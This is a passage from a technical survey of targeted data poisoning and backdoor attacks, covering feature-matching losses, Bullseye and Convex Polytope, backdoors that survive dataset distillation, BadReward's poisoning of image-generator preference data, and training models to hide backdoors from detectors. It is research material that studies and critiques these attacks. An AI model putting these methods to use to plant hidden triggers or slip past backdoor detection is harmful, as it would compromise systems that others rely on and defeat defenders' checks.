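None of the losses above involves the label that the victim's model gives to a target. The attacker minimises a distance and hopes that the model will give the targets the same label as the poisons. Whether it does depends on the victim's classifier. The easiest case to analyse is a linear classifier on a frozen feature extractor.

### Linear classifiers

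Suppose the classifier computes a score $s(x) = w^\top\varphi(x) + b$ and answers "ship" if the score is positive and "frog" if it is negative. Let $t_1, \dots, t_n$ be the targets, whose features are the references $r_j$. When one subtracts the poisons' average score from the targets' average score, $b$ cancels, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$
\left|\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n s(t_j) - \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s(x_i)\right| = \left|w^\top(\bar r - \bar z)\right| \le \|w\|\,\|\bar r - \bar z\| .
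$$

The last factor is the linear MMD, the distance that mean matching minimises.

Suppose a classifier with $\|w\| = 2$ gives the poisons an average score of 1. At a distance of 0.3, the targets' average score is at least $1 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.4$, which is on the ship side. At 0.6 the lower limit is $-0.2$, so the average could fall on the frog side. The guarantee ends at 0.5, which is the distance from the poisons' mean to the decision boundary. These limits assume the worst case, in which the gap between the means points straight towards the frog side. A gap parallel to the boundary would not change the average score.

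With a single target, as in the frog attack, the average score is the target's own score. With several targets, an average of 0.4 could come from scores of 2.4 and $-1.6$, and the model would still classify the second target as a frog. A quadratic-kernel distance of zero limits such failures, because the targets' scores then have the same average $a$ and variance $v$ as the poisons' scores. By Cantelli's inequality, the share of targets on the frog side is then at most $v/(v+a^2)$, which is 20% for $a = 1$ and $v = 0.25$.

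A small but nonzero Gaussian MMD does not limit how far the poisons, or even their mean, can be from the target. If 99 of 100 poisons are exactly on the target and the last is a distance $D$ away, the Gaussian MMD is at most $\sqrt2/100$, or about 0.014, however large $D$ is, but the poisons' mean is $D/100$ from the target.

The bound also assumes that the victim learns the poisons' label, which is harder when the poisons lie among frogs. When Aghakhani and colleagues tested Bullseye Polytope with five poisons, the trained victims classified only about 84% of the poisons as ships. The attack failed mainly on targets that had clean frogs close by.

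The bound helps to explain this failure. Suppose the victim gives the poisons an average score of 1 and gives a clean frog, at distance $d$ from the poisons' mean, a score of $-1$. The score changes by 2 over that distance, so $\|w\|$ is at least $2/d$, and the guarantee can hold only if the target is within $d/2$ of the poisons' mean. Moving the poisons among the frogs reduces the distance to the target, but it can also require a larger $\|w\|$.

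Finally, $\varphi$ and $w$ are the victim's, so a distance of 0.3 in a surrogate's feature space guarantees nothing about the victim's model. If the victim fine-tunes the extractor, the relevant distance is the one after fine-tuning.

### Classifiers of any kind

Another bound holds for any classifier, but it requires a stricter distance, called total variation. The total variation distance between two distributions, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

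*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang et al., 2025) applies this distance to an attack that changes labels but not images. A generator network learns to add a feature that some training images already have, often a shift in colour. The attacker relabels the training images that a second network scores highest for this feature, and later uses the generator to add the feature to other inputs. A discriminator keeps the generated images close to real ones, so the loss doesn't match poisons to targets directly.

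The bound appears in a 2026 revision of the paper. Let $P_{pois}$ be the distribution of the relabelled images and $P_T$ the distribution of the triggered inputs. Let $\eta$ be the victim's error on the poisons, meaning the probability that the trained model does not give an image from $P_{pois}$ the attacker's label. Write $A$ for the set of all inputs to which the model does give that label. By definition, $P_{pois}(A) = 1 - \eta$, and $P_T(A)$ is the attack success rate (ASR). Since the two probabilities of $A$ differ by at most the total variation,

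$$
\mathrm{ASR} = P_T(A) \;\ge\; P_{pois}(A) - \mathrm{TV}(P_T, P_{pois}) = 1 - \eta - \mathrm{TV}(P_T, P_{pois}).
$$

An error of 0.02 and a total variation of 0.05 guarantee a success rate of at least 93%. The same reasoning works for any loss between 0 and 1, so Xu and colleagues can extend it to regression and image segmentation.

Unlike the linear bound, this one covers the share of inputs that the model misclassifies, and it holds however the victim trains. But it is useless for the frog attack, because one frog and five ships have a total variation of 1 unless some of the ships are copies of the frog. At a total variation of 1, the bound guarantees only that the success rate is at least zero. Xu and colleagues also point out that the bound is conditional. It does not guarantee that training the generator will make the total variation small, that the victim will learn the label, or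 that the model will stay accurate on clean inputs.

An attack can also succeed without a small total variation. When 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels were changed, the model gave nearly every triggered input the attacker's label. Yet in a two-dimensional plot of the features, the triggered inputs filled a more concentrated region than the relabelled images did. Xu and colleagues suggest that the generated images show the feature more strongly than the training images do. For a linear classifier, such inputs could lie on the same side of the boundary as the poisons but farther from it, which would make the attack more reliable.

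A small MMD does not imply a small total variation. The converse does hold for a kernel with values between 0 and 1, because MMD is then at most twice the total variation. If one poison is at 0 and one target is at 0.01, their MMD under a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 is about 0.01, but their total variation is 1, and a classifier with its boundary at 0.005 separates them. This happens because MMD compares the averages of smooth functions, whereas a classifier's decision can change abruptly between two very close points.

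A linear classifier that scored this poison at 1 and this target at $-1$ would need a weight of size 200. The linear bound then allows the score to change by $200 \times 0.01 = 2$, so it does not rule out the gap between the two scores. To conclude anything from a small MMD, an attacker has to assume that the victim's classifier is not this steep near the poisons.

### Two arguments for matching only the mean

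Aghakhani and colleagues give two theoretical reasons why Bullseye Polytope might need to match only the mean.

In the theory of kernel mean embeddings, two distributions with the same average features are identical if the feature map is as descriptive as that of a characteristic kernel. Deep networks are closely related to kernel methods and often describe images better than standard kernels do, so Aghakhani and colleagues treat the average of the network's features as a description of the whole distribution of poisons.

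A network with finitely many features cannot meet this condition, however well it describes images. By Radon's theorem, any $d+2$ points in $d$ dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls intersect. With 512 features, any 514 images can therefore be split into two groups that have the same average features under suitable weights. The groups share no images, so the total variation distance between the two weighted groups is 1.

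The argument also requires too much when there is only one target. If equal averages implied equal distributions, matching the average would require every poison to be identical to the target frog, which the pixel budget forbids. Mean matching avoids this requirement only because averaging discards information.

The other reason is a theorem from *Deep Sets*, a paper by Zaheer and colleagues on functions whose input is a set. If the order of the elements does not matter, one can write such a function as

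$$
F(\{x_1, \dots, x_m\}) = g\!\left(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \psi(x_i)\right)
$$

for some maps $\psi$ and $g$. Aghakhani and colleagues take $F$ to be the whole process of training on the clean data plus the poisons and then classifying the target. Because training shuffles the data, they treat the order of the poisons as irrelevant. The prediction then depends on the poisons only through an average, and they argue that optimising an average loses nothing.

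The theorem guarantees that a suitable $\psi$ exists, but this map depends on $F$, and so on the clean data, the training procedure and the target. A case with a known solution shows what $\psi$ may have to contain. Suppose the victim freezes the extractor and fits a linear classifier by least squares, with labels of $+1$ and $-1$ and no intercept. If the poisons carry the label $+1$, the solution is

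$$
w = \left(\sum_{\text{clean}} z z^\top + \sum_{\text{poisons}} z z^\top\right)^{-1}\left(\sum_{\text{clean}} y z + \sum_{\text{poisons}} z\right).
$$

The poisons affect the victim's weights through their products $zz^\top$ as well as their features $z$. In one dimension, let both sums over the clean data equal 8, so that $w = 1$. Two poisons at 0 leave $w$ at 1, while poisons at $-1$ and $+1$ lower it to $8/10 = 0.8$, although both pairs have the same mean. For this victim, $\psi$ should therefore contain the features and their pairwise products. The quadratic kernel compares both, so the theorem supports using it here instead of the linear kernel.

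Even with the right $\psi$, the theorem does not imply that the best average equals the target's features, since $g$ is unknown. Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that their feature map may not be the one the theorem requires. They expect it to be a reasonable approximation if one also optimises over the map, but their attack keeps its surrogates fixed. Both arguments thus show that some feature map would make averages sufficient, but not that a surrogate network provides it, so support for mean matching has to come from experiments.

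### When training data passes through a matching step

In the frog attack, only the attacker ever computes a distance between features. Some training pipelines compute one too. Dataset condensation, also called dataset distillation, replaces a large dataset with a small synthetic one, often 10 or 50 images per class, that trains a model nearly as well. One family of methods adjusts the synthetic images $S$ to match the real images $X$:

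$$
\min_S\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left\|\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\varphi_\theta(x) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x' \in S}\varphi_\theta(x')\right\|^2 ,
$$

where $\varphi_\theta$ is a network with random weights $\theta$. Papers usually call this an MMD. For each network it is mean matching, but the average over networks equals a squared MMD with the kernel $k(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\varphi_\theta(x)^\top\varphi_\theta(x')]$. This kernel can be much richer than the linear kernel of one network, because it does not depend on a fixed, finite list of features.

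A small distance can preserve a backdoor. If a share $\rho$ of the images in a class carries a trigger, the mean features of the class shift by $\rho$ times the gap between the mean features of triggered and clean images. A synthetic set that closely matches the class must reproduce this shift, even if none of its images shows a visible trigger.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced backdoors of this kind in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*. Their attacker provides distillation as a service, so it controls the distillation but not the victim's training. Adding a trigger to one of 100 finished synthetic images had achieved a success rate of only 15%. Their Naive Attack instead adds a fixed white square to the original images before distillation, and Doorping keeps adjusting the trigger while distillation runs. Doorping's success rate was close to 100% in all their tests.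 However, one of the two distillation methods they used minimises the loss of the resulting model and the other matches gradients, so neither matches feature distributions.

#### A kernel analysis of what survives

Chung, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation*, asked why some triggers survive distillation. They studied kernel inducing points, a method that chooses synthetic data by the performance of a kernel regression trained on it. This method does not match distributions either, but its inner training problem has an exact solution, which makes the analysis possible. They trace the error on clean or triggered inputs to three sources and derive an upper bound for each:

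- Conflict loss is the error that remains when the model trains on the full poisoned dataset, because clean and triggered images demand incompatible answers.
- Projection loss is the change in the model's predictions when a small synthetic set replaces the full dataset.
- The generalization gap is the difference between the error on the poisoned dataset and the error on new inputs. Its bound grows with the largest distance between any two inputs of the kind in question.

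A larger trigger makes triggered images more alike, which reduces the last bound. Chung and colleagues tested this with white squares on CIFAR-10, distilled to 100 images. The success rate rose from 66% for a 2×2 square to 98% for an 8×8 square and 100% for a 32×32 square that covered the whole image, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The full-size trigger is hardly concealed, because it turns every input into the same blank image.

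They then blended a full-size trigger into the image at 30% strength. A plain white trigger succeeded 76% of the time. Their "relax-trigger", a pattern optimised to lower the conflict and projection losses, reached 100%.

The theory describes the kernel model, and some results did not carry over to an ordinary network. When Chung and colleagues trained a ResNet on 100 distilled images, the success rate of the 8×8 square fell from 98% to 13%, close to the 10% expected by chance with ten classes. The full-size white trigger still worked every time.

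#### SNEAKDOOR

*SNEAKDOOR* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) attacks condensation methods that do match distributions. The attacker has all the original data and sole control of the condensation, but does not know which network the victim will train. The attacker first condenses the clean data, trains a surrogate on the result and finds the two classes that the surrogate confuses most often, which become the source and target classes. The attacker then trains a generator to perturb each source image slightly, in a way specific to that image, so that the surrogate mistakes it for the target class. Finally, the attacker adds perturbed source images to the training data under the target label and condenses the target class again.

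The accompanying theory addresses whether the poison is concealed, not whether the attack succeeds. It assumes that classes form smooth surfaces in feature space and that a change of at most $c$ in any pixel moves the features by at most $Lc$. It defines $\delta$ as the largest distance from any source-class feature to the nearest clean target-class feature. If the perturbation changes each pixel by at most $c$, the features of a triggered image lie within $Lc + \delta$ of some clean target-class feature. Clean images have distance zero, so if a fraction $\rho$ of the class is poisoned, the average distance over the class is at most $\rho(Lc + \delta)$.

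Yang and colleagues go on to bound the difference between the condensed datasets themselves. Assuming a strongly convex regulariser with constant $\mu$ and weight $\lambda$, they state that

$$
\mathrm{MMD}(S_{clean}, S_{pois}) \le \frac{L^2\rho\,(Lc + \delta)}{\lambda\mu}.
$$

The proof does not establish this result. It bounds the distance between means by the distance to the nearest clean feature, but the means can be much farther apart. Suppose the clean features are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the source features evenly from 8 to 10, with no perturbation. Every source feature coincides with a possible clean one, so $\delta = 0$, but the means are 5 and 9. If half of the mixture comes from the source class, the mixture's mean is 7, which is 2 away from the clean mean, while the proof allows a distance of 0. A later step compares gradients at two different synthetic sets as if only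 the real data had changed, which is not valid for a non-convex loss.

The experimental results are stronger than the theory. Yang and colleagues tested SNEAKDOOR on five datasets with four condensation methods, using 50 synthetic images per class, and its success rate was at least 97% in all 20 combinations. They also tested the earlier triggers. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10, with "simple" referring to the plain white trigger of Chung and colleagues.

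| Condensation method | What it matches | Simple | Relax-trigger | Doorping | SNEAKDOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM | Mean features | 59.0% | 100% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| IDM | Mean features, with an updated extractor | 14.2% | 52.2% | 16.5% | 97.5% |
| DAM | Attention maps | 67.4% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |
| DC | Gradients | 65.7% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

Relax-trigger thus works well on DM, although Chung and colleagues designed it for a different kind of distillation. The low figures for IDM show that matching distributions does not by itself preserve every trigger. SNEAKDOOR is less reliable when the victim's network differs from the one used for condensation. Excluding DC, its success rate was below 90% in 6 of 27 such tests, with a low of 54%.

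Lowering $\rho$ shrinks the bound on the average distance, which helps concealment, but it also lowers the success rate. On the STL-10 image dataset with DAM, SNEAKDOOR succeeded 99% of the time with one triggered image for every two clean ones in the target class, and 51% with one for every ten. With DM, the rates were 97% and 88%.

The high success rate for DM at the lower ratio could also come from the perturbations themselves. The generator learns perturbations that fool a surrogate trained on clean condensed data, so they might also fool a victim trained on such data. The rise with $\rho$ shows that the poisons contribute, but these success rates do not separate the poisons' effect from that of the perturbation alone.

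## Transfer-learning experiments: matching one target, a hull or a mean

Three attacks dominate the transfer-learning experiments on feature matching: Feature Collision (2018), Convex Polytope (2019) and Bullseye Polytope (2020, final version 2021). Convex Polytope only needs some weighted average of the poisons' features to match the target. In 2026, Han and colleagues still used Feature Collision and Bullseye Polytope as test attacks, and assumed the attacker knew the pre-trained extractor.

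### Feature Collision

Shafahi and colleagues begin with a base image $x_b$ from the class that they want the model to answer, such as a dog when the target is a fish. They then solve

$$
x_p = \arg\min_{x}\ \|\varphi(x) - \varphi(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - x_b\|^2 .
$$

The first term is the pairwise distance to the target $x_t$. The second keeps the poison's pixels close to the base image, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

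In the dog and fish task, Shafahi and colleagues attacked 1,099 test images one at a time, using a single poison for each. Every attack succeeded, and the median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. They stopped optimising each poison when its features came within 3 units of the target's, which was the smallest distance between any two training images, or when they reached the iteration limit. The success rate was still 100% when they limited each pixel's change to 2 levels out of 255.

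The attacker in this experiment had the victim's own extractor. To attack unknown networks, Zhu and colleagues summed the feature distance over $m$ poisons $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and $M$ surrogates $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_M$:

$$
L_{FC} = \sum_{s=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\|\varphi_s(x_i) - \varphi_s(x_t)\|^2}{\|\varphi_s(x_t)\|^2} .
$$

Dividing by the size of the target's features prevents any one surrogate from dominating the sum. In the frog experiment, with five poisons and 18 surrogates, this version succeeded on at most half of the targets for each victim network.

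Zhu and colleagues blame the strictness of the loss. A feature vector has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and each poison has to match the target on all of them in every surrogate. The optimiser often achieves this by making the target visible in the poison image. In one example, an altered photograph of a hook contained almost a whole fish, which a human checker would notice. Even an exact match in the surrogates may not carry over to the victim's network.

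### Convex Polytope

Zhu and colleagues therefore looked for the loosest condition that would still guarantee success against a linear classifier. They proved that two statements are equivalent:

- Every linear classifier that labels all the poisons "ship" also labels the target "ship".
- The target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1.

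The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of the poisons. For two poisons it is the line segment between them, and for three it is a triangle.

The region that a linear classifier labels "ship" is convex, so if it contains all the poisons, it also contains their hull. Conversely, suppose the target lies outside the hull, and let $u$ be the point of the hull nearest to it. The plane through $u$ perpendicular to the line from the target to $u$ has no poison on the target's side. Moving this plane slightly towards the target gives a classifier that labels every poison "ship" and the target "frog".

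The resulting loss measures the distance from the target to the hull in each surrogate:

$$
L_{CP} = \min_{c}\ \frac12\sum_{s=1}^{M} \frac{\big\|\varphi_s(x_t) - \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_{s,i}\,\varphi_s(x_i)\big\|^2}{\|\varphi_s(x_t)\|^2}, \qquad c_{s,i} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_{s,i} = 1 .
$$

The optimiser alternates between finding the best coefficients $c$ for the current poisons and taking one gradient step on the pixels, within the pixel budget. Zhu and colleagues also apply dropout to the surrogates, switching off random units at each step, so that the poisons do not overfit to a few particular networks.

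The looser loss worked better, with success rates close to or above 50% on most of the eight victim networks and fewer visible traces of the frog in the poisons. When the victim fine-tuned the whole network, matching only the last layer almost never succeeded. Zhu and colleagues then matched several layers at once, which raised the success rate above 60% on every victim that shared an architecture with a surrogate.

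### Why the optimiser stops at the edge of the hull

Once the target is inside the hull, some choice of coefficients reproduces its features exactly, so the loss is zero. The gradient is also zero, whether the target is at the centre or barely inside. Because the optimiser starts with the target outside the hull, it tends to stop when the target reaches the edge.

In a one-dimensional example, the target is at 1 and two poisons are at 2 and 4. The nearest point of the hull is the poison at 2, so the best coefficients are 1 and 0. The gradient on each poison is proportional to its coefficient, so only the nearer poison moves. When it reaches the target, the loss is zero and the hull is the interval from 1 to 4, with the target at one end. If the victim's network maps the target to 0.5 instead, the target is outside the hull and the guarantee no longer holds.

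Aghakhani and colleagues observed this imbalance in practice. They started Convex Polytope with equal coefficients, but these became unequal from the first steps because the fit gives more weight to poisons that are already close to the target. The entropy of the coefficients, which measures how evenly the weight is spread, settled at about 1.70 bits. This is equivalent to an even split among about three poisons, whereas five equal coefficients would give 2.32 bits.

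### Equal coefficients and mean matching

Bullseye Polytope fixes every coefficient at $1/m$. The weighted average becomes the ordinary mean, and the loss becomes

$$
L_{BP} = \frac12\sum_{s=1}^{M} \frac{\big\|\varphi_s(x_t) - \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\varphi_s(x_i)\big\|^2}{\|\varphi_s(x_t)\|^2} .
$$

This is mean matching with a single target. In the one-dimensional example, the poisons start with a mean of 3, so both move down by 2, to 0 and 2. The target is now in the middle of the hull, so its features can shift by up to 1 in either direction without leaving the hull.

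The Feature Collision loss penalises the variance of the poisons as well as the distance between their mean and the target, whereas Bullseye Polytope lets the poisons stay far from the target as long as their deviations cancel. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore point out that Zhu and colleagues were wrong to describe the Feature Collision loss as a special case of Convex Polytope with equal coefficients.

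Five poisons span at most four dimensions, so in a feature space with 512 dimensions their hull has no interior, and almost any change of network moves the target off it. The proof therefore rarely applies exactly to a victim with an unknown extractor. The earlier bound for linear classifiers is a better guide for such a victim. Under that bound, the attack works if the poisons score highly and the weighted average of their features stays close enough to the target's. If the victim's network displaces each poison's features by an independent random error of the same typical size, the squared error of the weighted average is proportional to $\sum_i c_i^2$, which is 1 if one poison carries all the weight and 0.2 if five share it equally. Equal coefficients also make the attack depend less on whether the victim learns the label of any one poison. Errors in real networks are unlikely to be fully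 independent, but this averaging may explain why centring the target helps even when the target falls outside the hull in the victim's network.

### Success rates and crafting times

Aghakhani and colleagues compared the two attacks on the frog and ship task, using 50 different frogs as targets. They tested each set of five poisons on eight victim networks, for 400 trials per attack. For end-to-end transfer learning, they used 12 surrogates from four architectures, instead of the usual 18 surrogates, and matched several layers.

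Dropout makes the Bullseye loss noisy, since the mean of the poisons' features changes with every random draw. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore also tested a version that averages each poison's features over three draws.

| Attack | Linear: success after 800 steps | Linear: minutes for 4,000 steps | End-to-end: gain over Convex Polytope | End-to-end: minutes for 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
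| Convex Polytope | 37.25% | 1,002 | – | 1,180 |
| Bullseye Polytope, one draw | 42.5% | 47 | 18.25 points | 15 |
| Bullseye Polytope, three draws | 47.25% | 88 | 26.75 points | 98 |

For linear transfer learning, the difference in time is much clearer than the difference in success. At 800 steps, Bullseye Polytope with one draw succeeded in 170 trials and Convex Polytope in 149, and those trials share only 50 targets. The paper's headline gain of 7.44 points is for the three-draw version, averaged over the whole crafting run.

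Bullseye Polytope's gain over Convex Polytope is larger in end-to-end transfer learning, but Aghakhani and colleagues cut those runs from 4,000 steps to 1,500. Bullseye Polytope converges faster, so the shorter runs may account for part of its lead. Neither attack transferred well to GoogLeNet, whose architecture differs most from those of the surrogates.

Most of the extra time goes to the search for coefficients. Zhu and colleagues expected this step to take little computation because each surrogate has only five coefficients, but Aghakhani and colleagues found that it took about 15 of the 17 hours needed for one target. They believe a better implementation could shorten it, but they left the original code unchanged to keep the comparison fair. Some of the gap is therefore due to the implementation rather than the loss.

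Using ten poisons instead of five widens the gap. Convex Polytope then took 603 minutes to run 800 steps and succeeded 51.25% of the time, while Bullseye Polytope took seven minutes and succeeded 57.75% of the time.

#### Testing whether the centre matters

Bullseye Polytope does better partly because it places the target at the centre, and not only because its fixed coefficients make the optimisation easier. To separate the two effects, Aghakhani and colleagues ran the attack with nine other sets of fixed coefficients, some nearly equal and others dominated by one or two poisons. Attacks with more even coefficients generally succeeded more often, especially against architectures that were absent from the surrogates.

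#### Surrogates trained on other data

In these comparisons, the attacker trained the surrogates on the same images as the victim's extractor. Aghakhani and colleagues relaxed this assumption by training the victim's extractor on 2,400 images per class and varying the surrogates' training images. When half of the images were the same, Bullseye Polytope still led, by 8.56 points with three draws. When the two sets had no images in common, both attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time and Bullseye Polytope had hardly any advantage.

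Mean matching thus depends on surrogates whose features resemble the victim's. The test in which the surrogates and the victim shared no images is closer to what an outside attacker would face, although the surrogates' images still came from the same ten CIFAR-10 classes.

### Why some targets resist

Aghakhani and colleagues blame most failures on clean frogs close to the target, which can outweigh the poisons.

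Two of their experiments support this explanation. In the first, the success rate rose from 28% with three poisons to 42.5% with five, 49.5% with seven and 57.75% with ten. The matching loss generally did not fall as poisons were added, so a closer match cannot explain the improvement. A larger group of poisons is more likely to outnumber the clean frogs around the target.

The second experiment varied the pixel budget. The success rate rose from 4.5% at a budget of 0.01 to 33% at 0.03 and about 40% at 0.05, then stayed between 39% and 44% up to 0.3. The matching loss also stopped improving at about 0.05. For this attack, raising the budget beyond that point made the poisons more visible but not much more effective.

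The choice of target affects how often poisoning succeeds. When Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks, their attack succeeded on 70% of the aeroplanes that the clean network had classified with the least confidence, compared with 53% of randomly chosen ones. Such outliers have fewer neighbours of their own class, so the attack can more easily get them misclassified.

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) found similar variation with gradient matching, which does not compare features. The study tried to give each of 100 aeroplane photographs each of the nine wrong labels, with eight trials per combination. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of combinations succeeded in all eight trials and 17.44% succeeded in less than 40% of them.

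Success also depends on the pair of classes. Aghakhani and colleagues ran the three-draw version on all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with five targets per pair and eight victims, and it succeeded 40.83% of the time on average. Turning frogs into ships worked best, in 35 of 40 trials, while turning ships into frogs never worked. The same attack had succeeded only 47.25% of the time on fifty frogs, so five targets are too few to rank the pairs reliably. Still, the overall average suggests that the standard frog and ship task somewhat overstates how well the attack works on other classes.

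### Several views of one object

An attacker may know which object the model will see but not the angle. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore replaced the features of the single target with the mean features of $n$ views $t_1, \dots, t_n$:

$$
L_{multi} = \frac12\sum_{s=1}^{M} \frac{\big\|\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\varphi_s(t_j) - \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\varphi_s(x_i)\big\|^2}{\big\|\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\varphi_s(t_j)\big\|^2} .
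$$

This is the first of these losses to compare two sets.

They tested it on photographs of cars taken every three or four degrees around a full turn. They chose "frog" as the wrong label rather than "ship" because the networks already tended to mistake cars for ships. They used only the 14 cars that the clean models recognised at least 90% of the time, crafted the poisons from evenly spaced views, and tested on the remaining angles. The number of poisons stayed at five.

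In linear transfer learning, using five views instead of one raised the success rate on unseen views by more than 16 points, to about 50%. In end-to-end transfer learning, the three-draw version gained 12 points. With five views, Bullseye Polytope beat Convex Polytope by 14 points.

The loss matches only the mean of the views, although Aghakhani and colleagues describe it as matching their distribution. The front and side of a car may have quite different features, and their average may not resemble any real view. The results show that matching the mean helps reach views the attacker has not seen. Aghakhani and colleagues did not test whether also matching the spread of the views would help.

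### Features that no image reaches

All these attacks assume that small changes to an image can bring its features close to a chosen point. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, measured how much less effective an attack becomes when this assumption fails. Their attacker wants to lower the model's overall accuracy, so there is no single target. The victim trains a linear classifier on a frozen extractor that the attacker knows.

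The attack has three stages. The attacker first picks the weights of a linear classifier that performs badly. The next step is to compute feature vectors that would make training settle on those weights, by choosing them so that their training gradient cancels the gradient of the clean data. Finally, for each desired vector $\zeta$, the attacker looks for a real image by minimising

$$
\|\varphi(x) - \zeta\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - x_b\|^2 ,
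$$

where $x_b$ is the clean training image whose features are closest to $\zeta$. This is the Feature Collision loss with a computed vector in place of the target's features. It is also pairwise, since each poison has its own vector to match.

Lu and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 poisons, equal to 3% of the clean training set. When they added the desired feature vectors directly to the training data, accuracy fell 36.6 points, from 89.7% to 53.1%. Images matched to those vectors with $\beta = 0.25$ lowered it by only 6.3 points. Loosening the limits on the pixels to $\beta = 0.05$ increased the drop to 14.4 points, but people could easily spot the altered images, whose pixel values were up to 5.5 times the normal range.

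With a larger extractor trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs, the matched images lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 21.5 points, compared with 43 points for the feature vectors themselves. This extractor at first seemed easier to attack, but about 12% of the images had abnormal pixel values, and removing them cut the drop to 7.2 points. Lu and colleagues found similar gaps with a vision transformer and with an extractor trained on images and captions.

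Lu and colleagues find it surprising that the features $\zeta$ are hard to match, because tiny changes to an image can move its features a long way. But moving features far in some direction is easier than making hundreds of coordinates match a chosen point. The target in the frog attack is a real photograph, whereas there may be no natural image with the features $\zeta$. Lu and colleagues did not try matching only the mean of the desired vectors, which might make the problem easier but would not necessarily preserve the gradient that the attack needs.

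### Feature collision in preference data

Image generators provide another setting with a frozen extractor. Developers often refine a generator using human preferences. People choose the better of two images for the same prompt, and training makes the generator favour images like the chosen ones. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) attack this stage in *The Alignment Illusion* with a method called BadReward.

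The attacker wants a phrase in the prompt to act as a trigger for some unrequested concept. For example, a request for fruit should produce strawberries, or a request for a CEO should produce a bald one. To make a poison, the attacker takes a good image $x_b$ without the concept and an image $x_c$ that shows it, and solves

$$
\min_{x}\ \|g(x) - g(x_c)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_b\|_\infty \le \varepsilon ,
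$$

where $g$ is the frozen image encoder in the training system. The attacker then submits the result alongside a visibly worse image. Annotators choose the better-looking one, and training associates the hidden features of the concept with a high reward. The objective is Feature Collision again, with one poison and one image to match, and the attacker must know $g$.

Duan and colleagues showed each of 120 such pairs to three annotators in a blind test. As planned, the annotators preferred the altered image in about 92% of the pairs and flagged fewer than 1% as anomalous. The attack changed how training scored images most strongly at a pixel budget of 8/255, roughly where the feature distance also stopped falling.

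Duan and colleagues poisoned 2% of the preference data and tested six pairs of trigger and concept on two generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They refined each generator separately with Diffusion-DPO, which trains directly on the preferences, and with Flow-GRPO, which trains a reward model on them and then rewards the generator for images that this model scores highly. The concept appeared in 41–97% of triggered images in 22 of the 24 combinations. The clean generators had shown it in at most 27%, and usually in less than 10%.

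The two exceptions were attempts to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in anime style, which reached 16% with Diffusion-DPO and 2% with Flow-GRPO. The reward model had learned to give anime cats higher scores, so the attack on the preference data had worked. Duan and colleagues suggest that the generator was the obstacle. Flow-GRPO can reinforce only images that the generator already produces sometimes, and the clean model had drawn no anime cats in 256 attempts.

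## Experiments on which layers to match

Bullseye Polytope matches several layers at once when the victim will fine-tune the whole network, so that the poisons stay close to the target as the features change. Most experiments that compare layers, however, study how to conceal a backdoor that already works, such as a white square that makes the model classify frogs as ships. A defender who suspects a backdoor can collect the features of every image the model classifies as a ship and look for two groups. The attacker therefore wants triggered frogs to have the same distribution of features as clean ships, and has to choose which layers to match.

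### How a difference disappears between layers

Each layer applies a fixed function to the output of the layer before it. Let $P_l$ and $Q_l$ be the distributions of the output of layer $l$ for triggered frogs and for clean ships. Two images with identical outputs at one layer have identical outputs at every later layer, so the total variation distance can only shrink:

$$
\mathrm{TV}(P_{l+1}, Q_{l+1}) \le \mathrm{TV}(P_l, Q_l).
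$$

An exact match at a middle layer guarantees an exact match at the last hidden layer. The reverse is not true, because a layer can map different inputs to the same output.

Suppose one unit in a middle layer responds to ships and another responds to the white square. A clean ship gives the values (1, 0) and a triggered frog gives (0, 1). If the next layer adds the two values, both images give 1. A defender can then separate the two groups perfectly at the middle layer but can't tell them apart at the next one. An attacker who penalises only the distance at the last hidden layer can lower the loss by teaching the network such a sum, without changing the middle layer.

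Matching only the middle layer is also risky, because matches are approximate in practice and large weights in later layers can magnify the small differences that remain. MMD and Wasserstein distances, unlike total variation, can therefore grow from one layer to the next.

The inequality also limits which images the attacker can match. If the model classifies 99% of triggered frogs and 1% of clean frogs as ships, the total variation between these two groups is at least 0.98 at every layer. Triggered frogs can resemble clean ships, but not clean frogs or a balanced mixture of all ten classes. The model classifies only about 10% of such a mixture as ships, so the total variation between it and the triggered frogs is at least 0.89.

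### Matching the last hidden layer during training

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, studied an attacker who controls the training. They matched features at the last hidden layer, which most defences inspect because it contains the network's highest-level features. They first trained a model in the ordinary way on data in which 5% of the images had a white 4×4 square in one corner and the attacker's label. They then continued training with a discriminator that tries to recognise triggered images from their features. The model minimises

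$$
\mathcal{L}_{class} - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{disc},
$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{disc}$ is the discriminator's loss and $\lambda$ a weight. The model thus learns to give the intended labels while making the discriminator fail.

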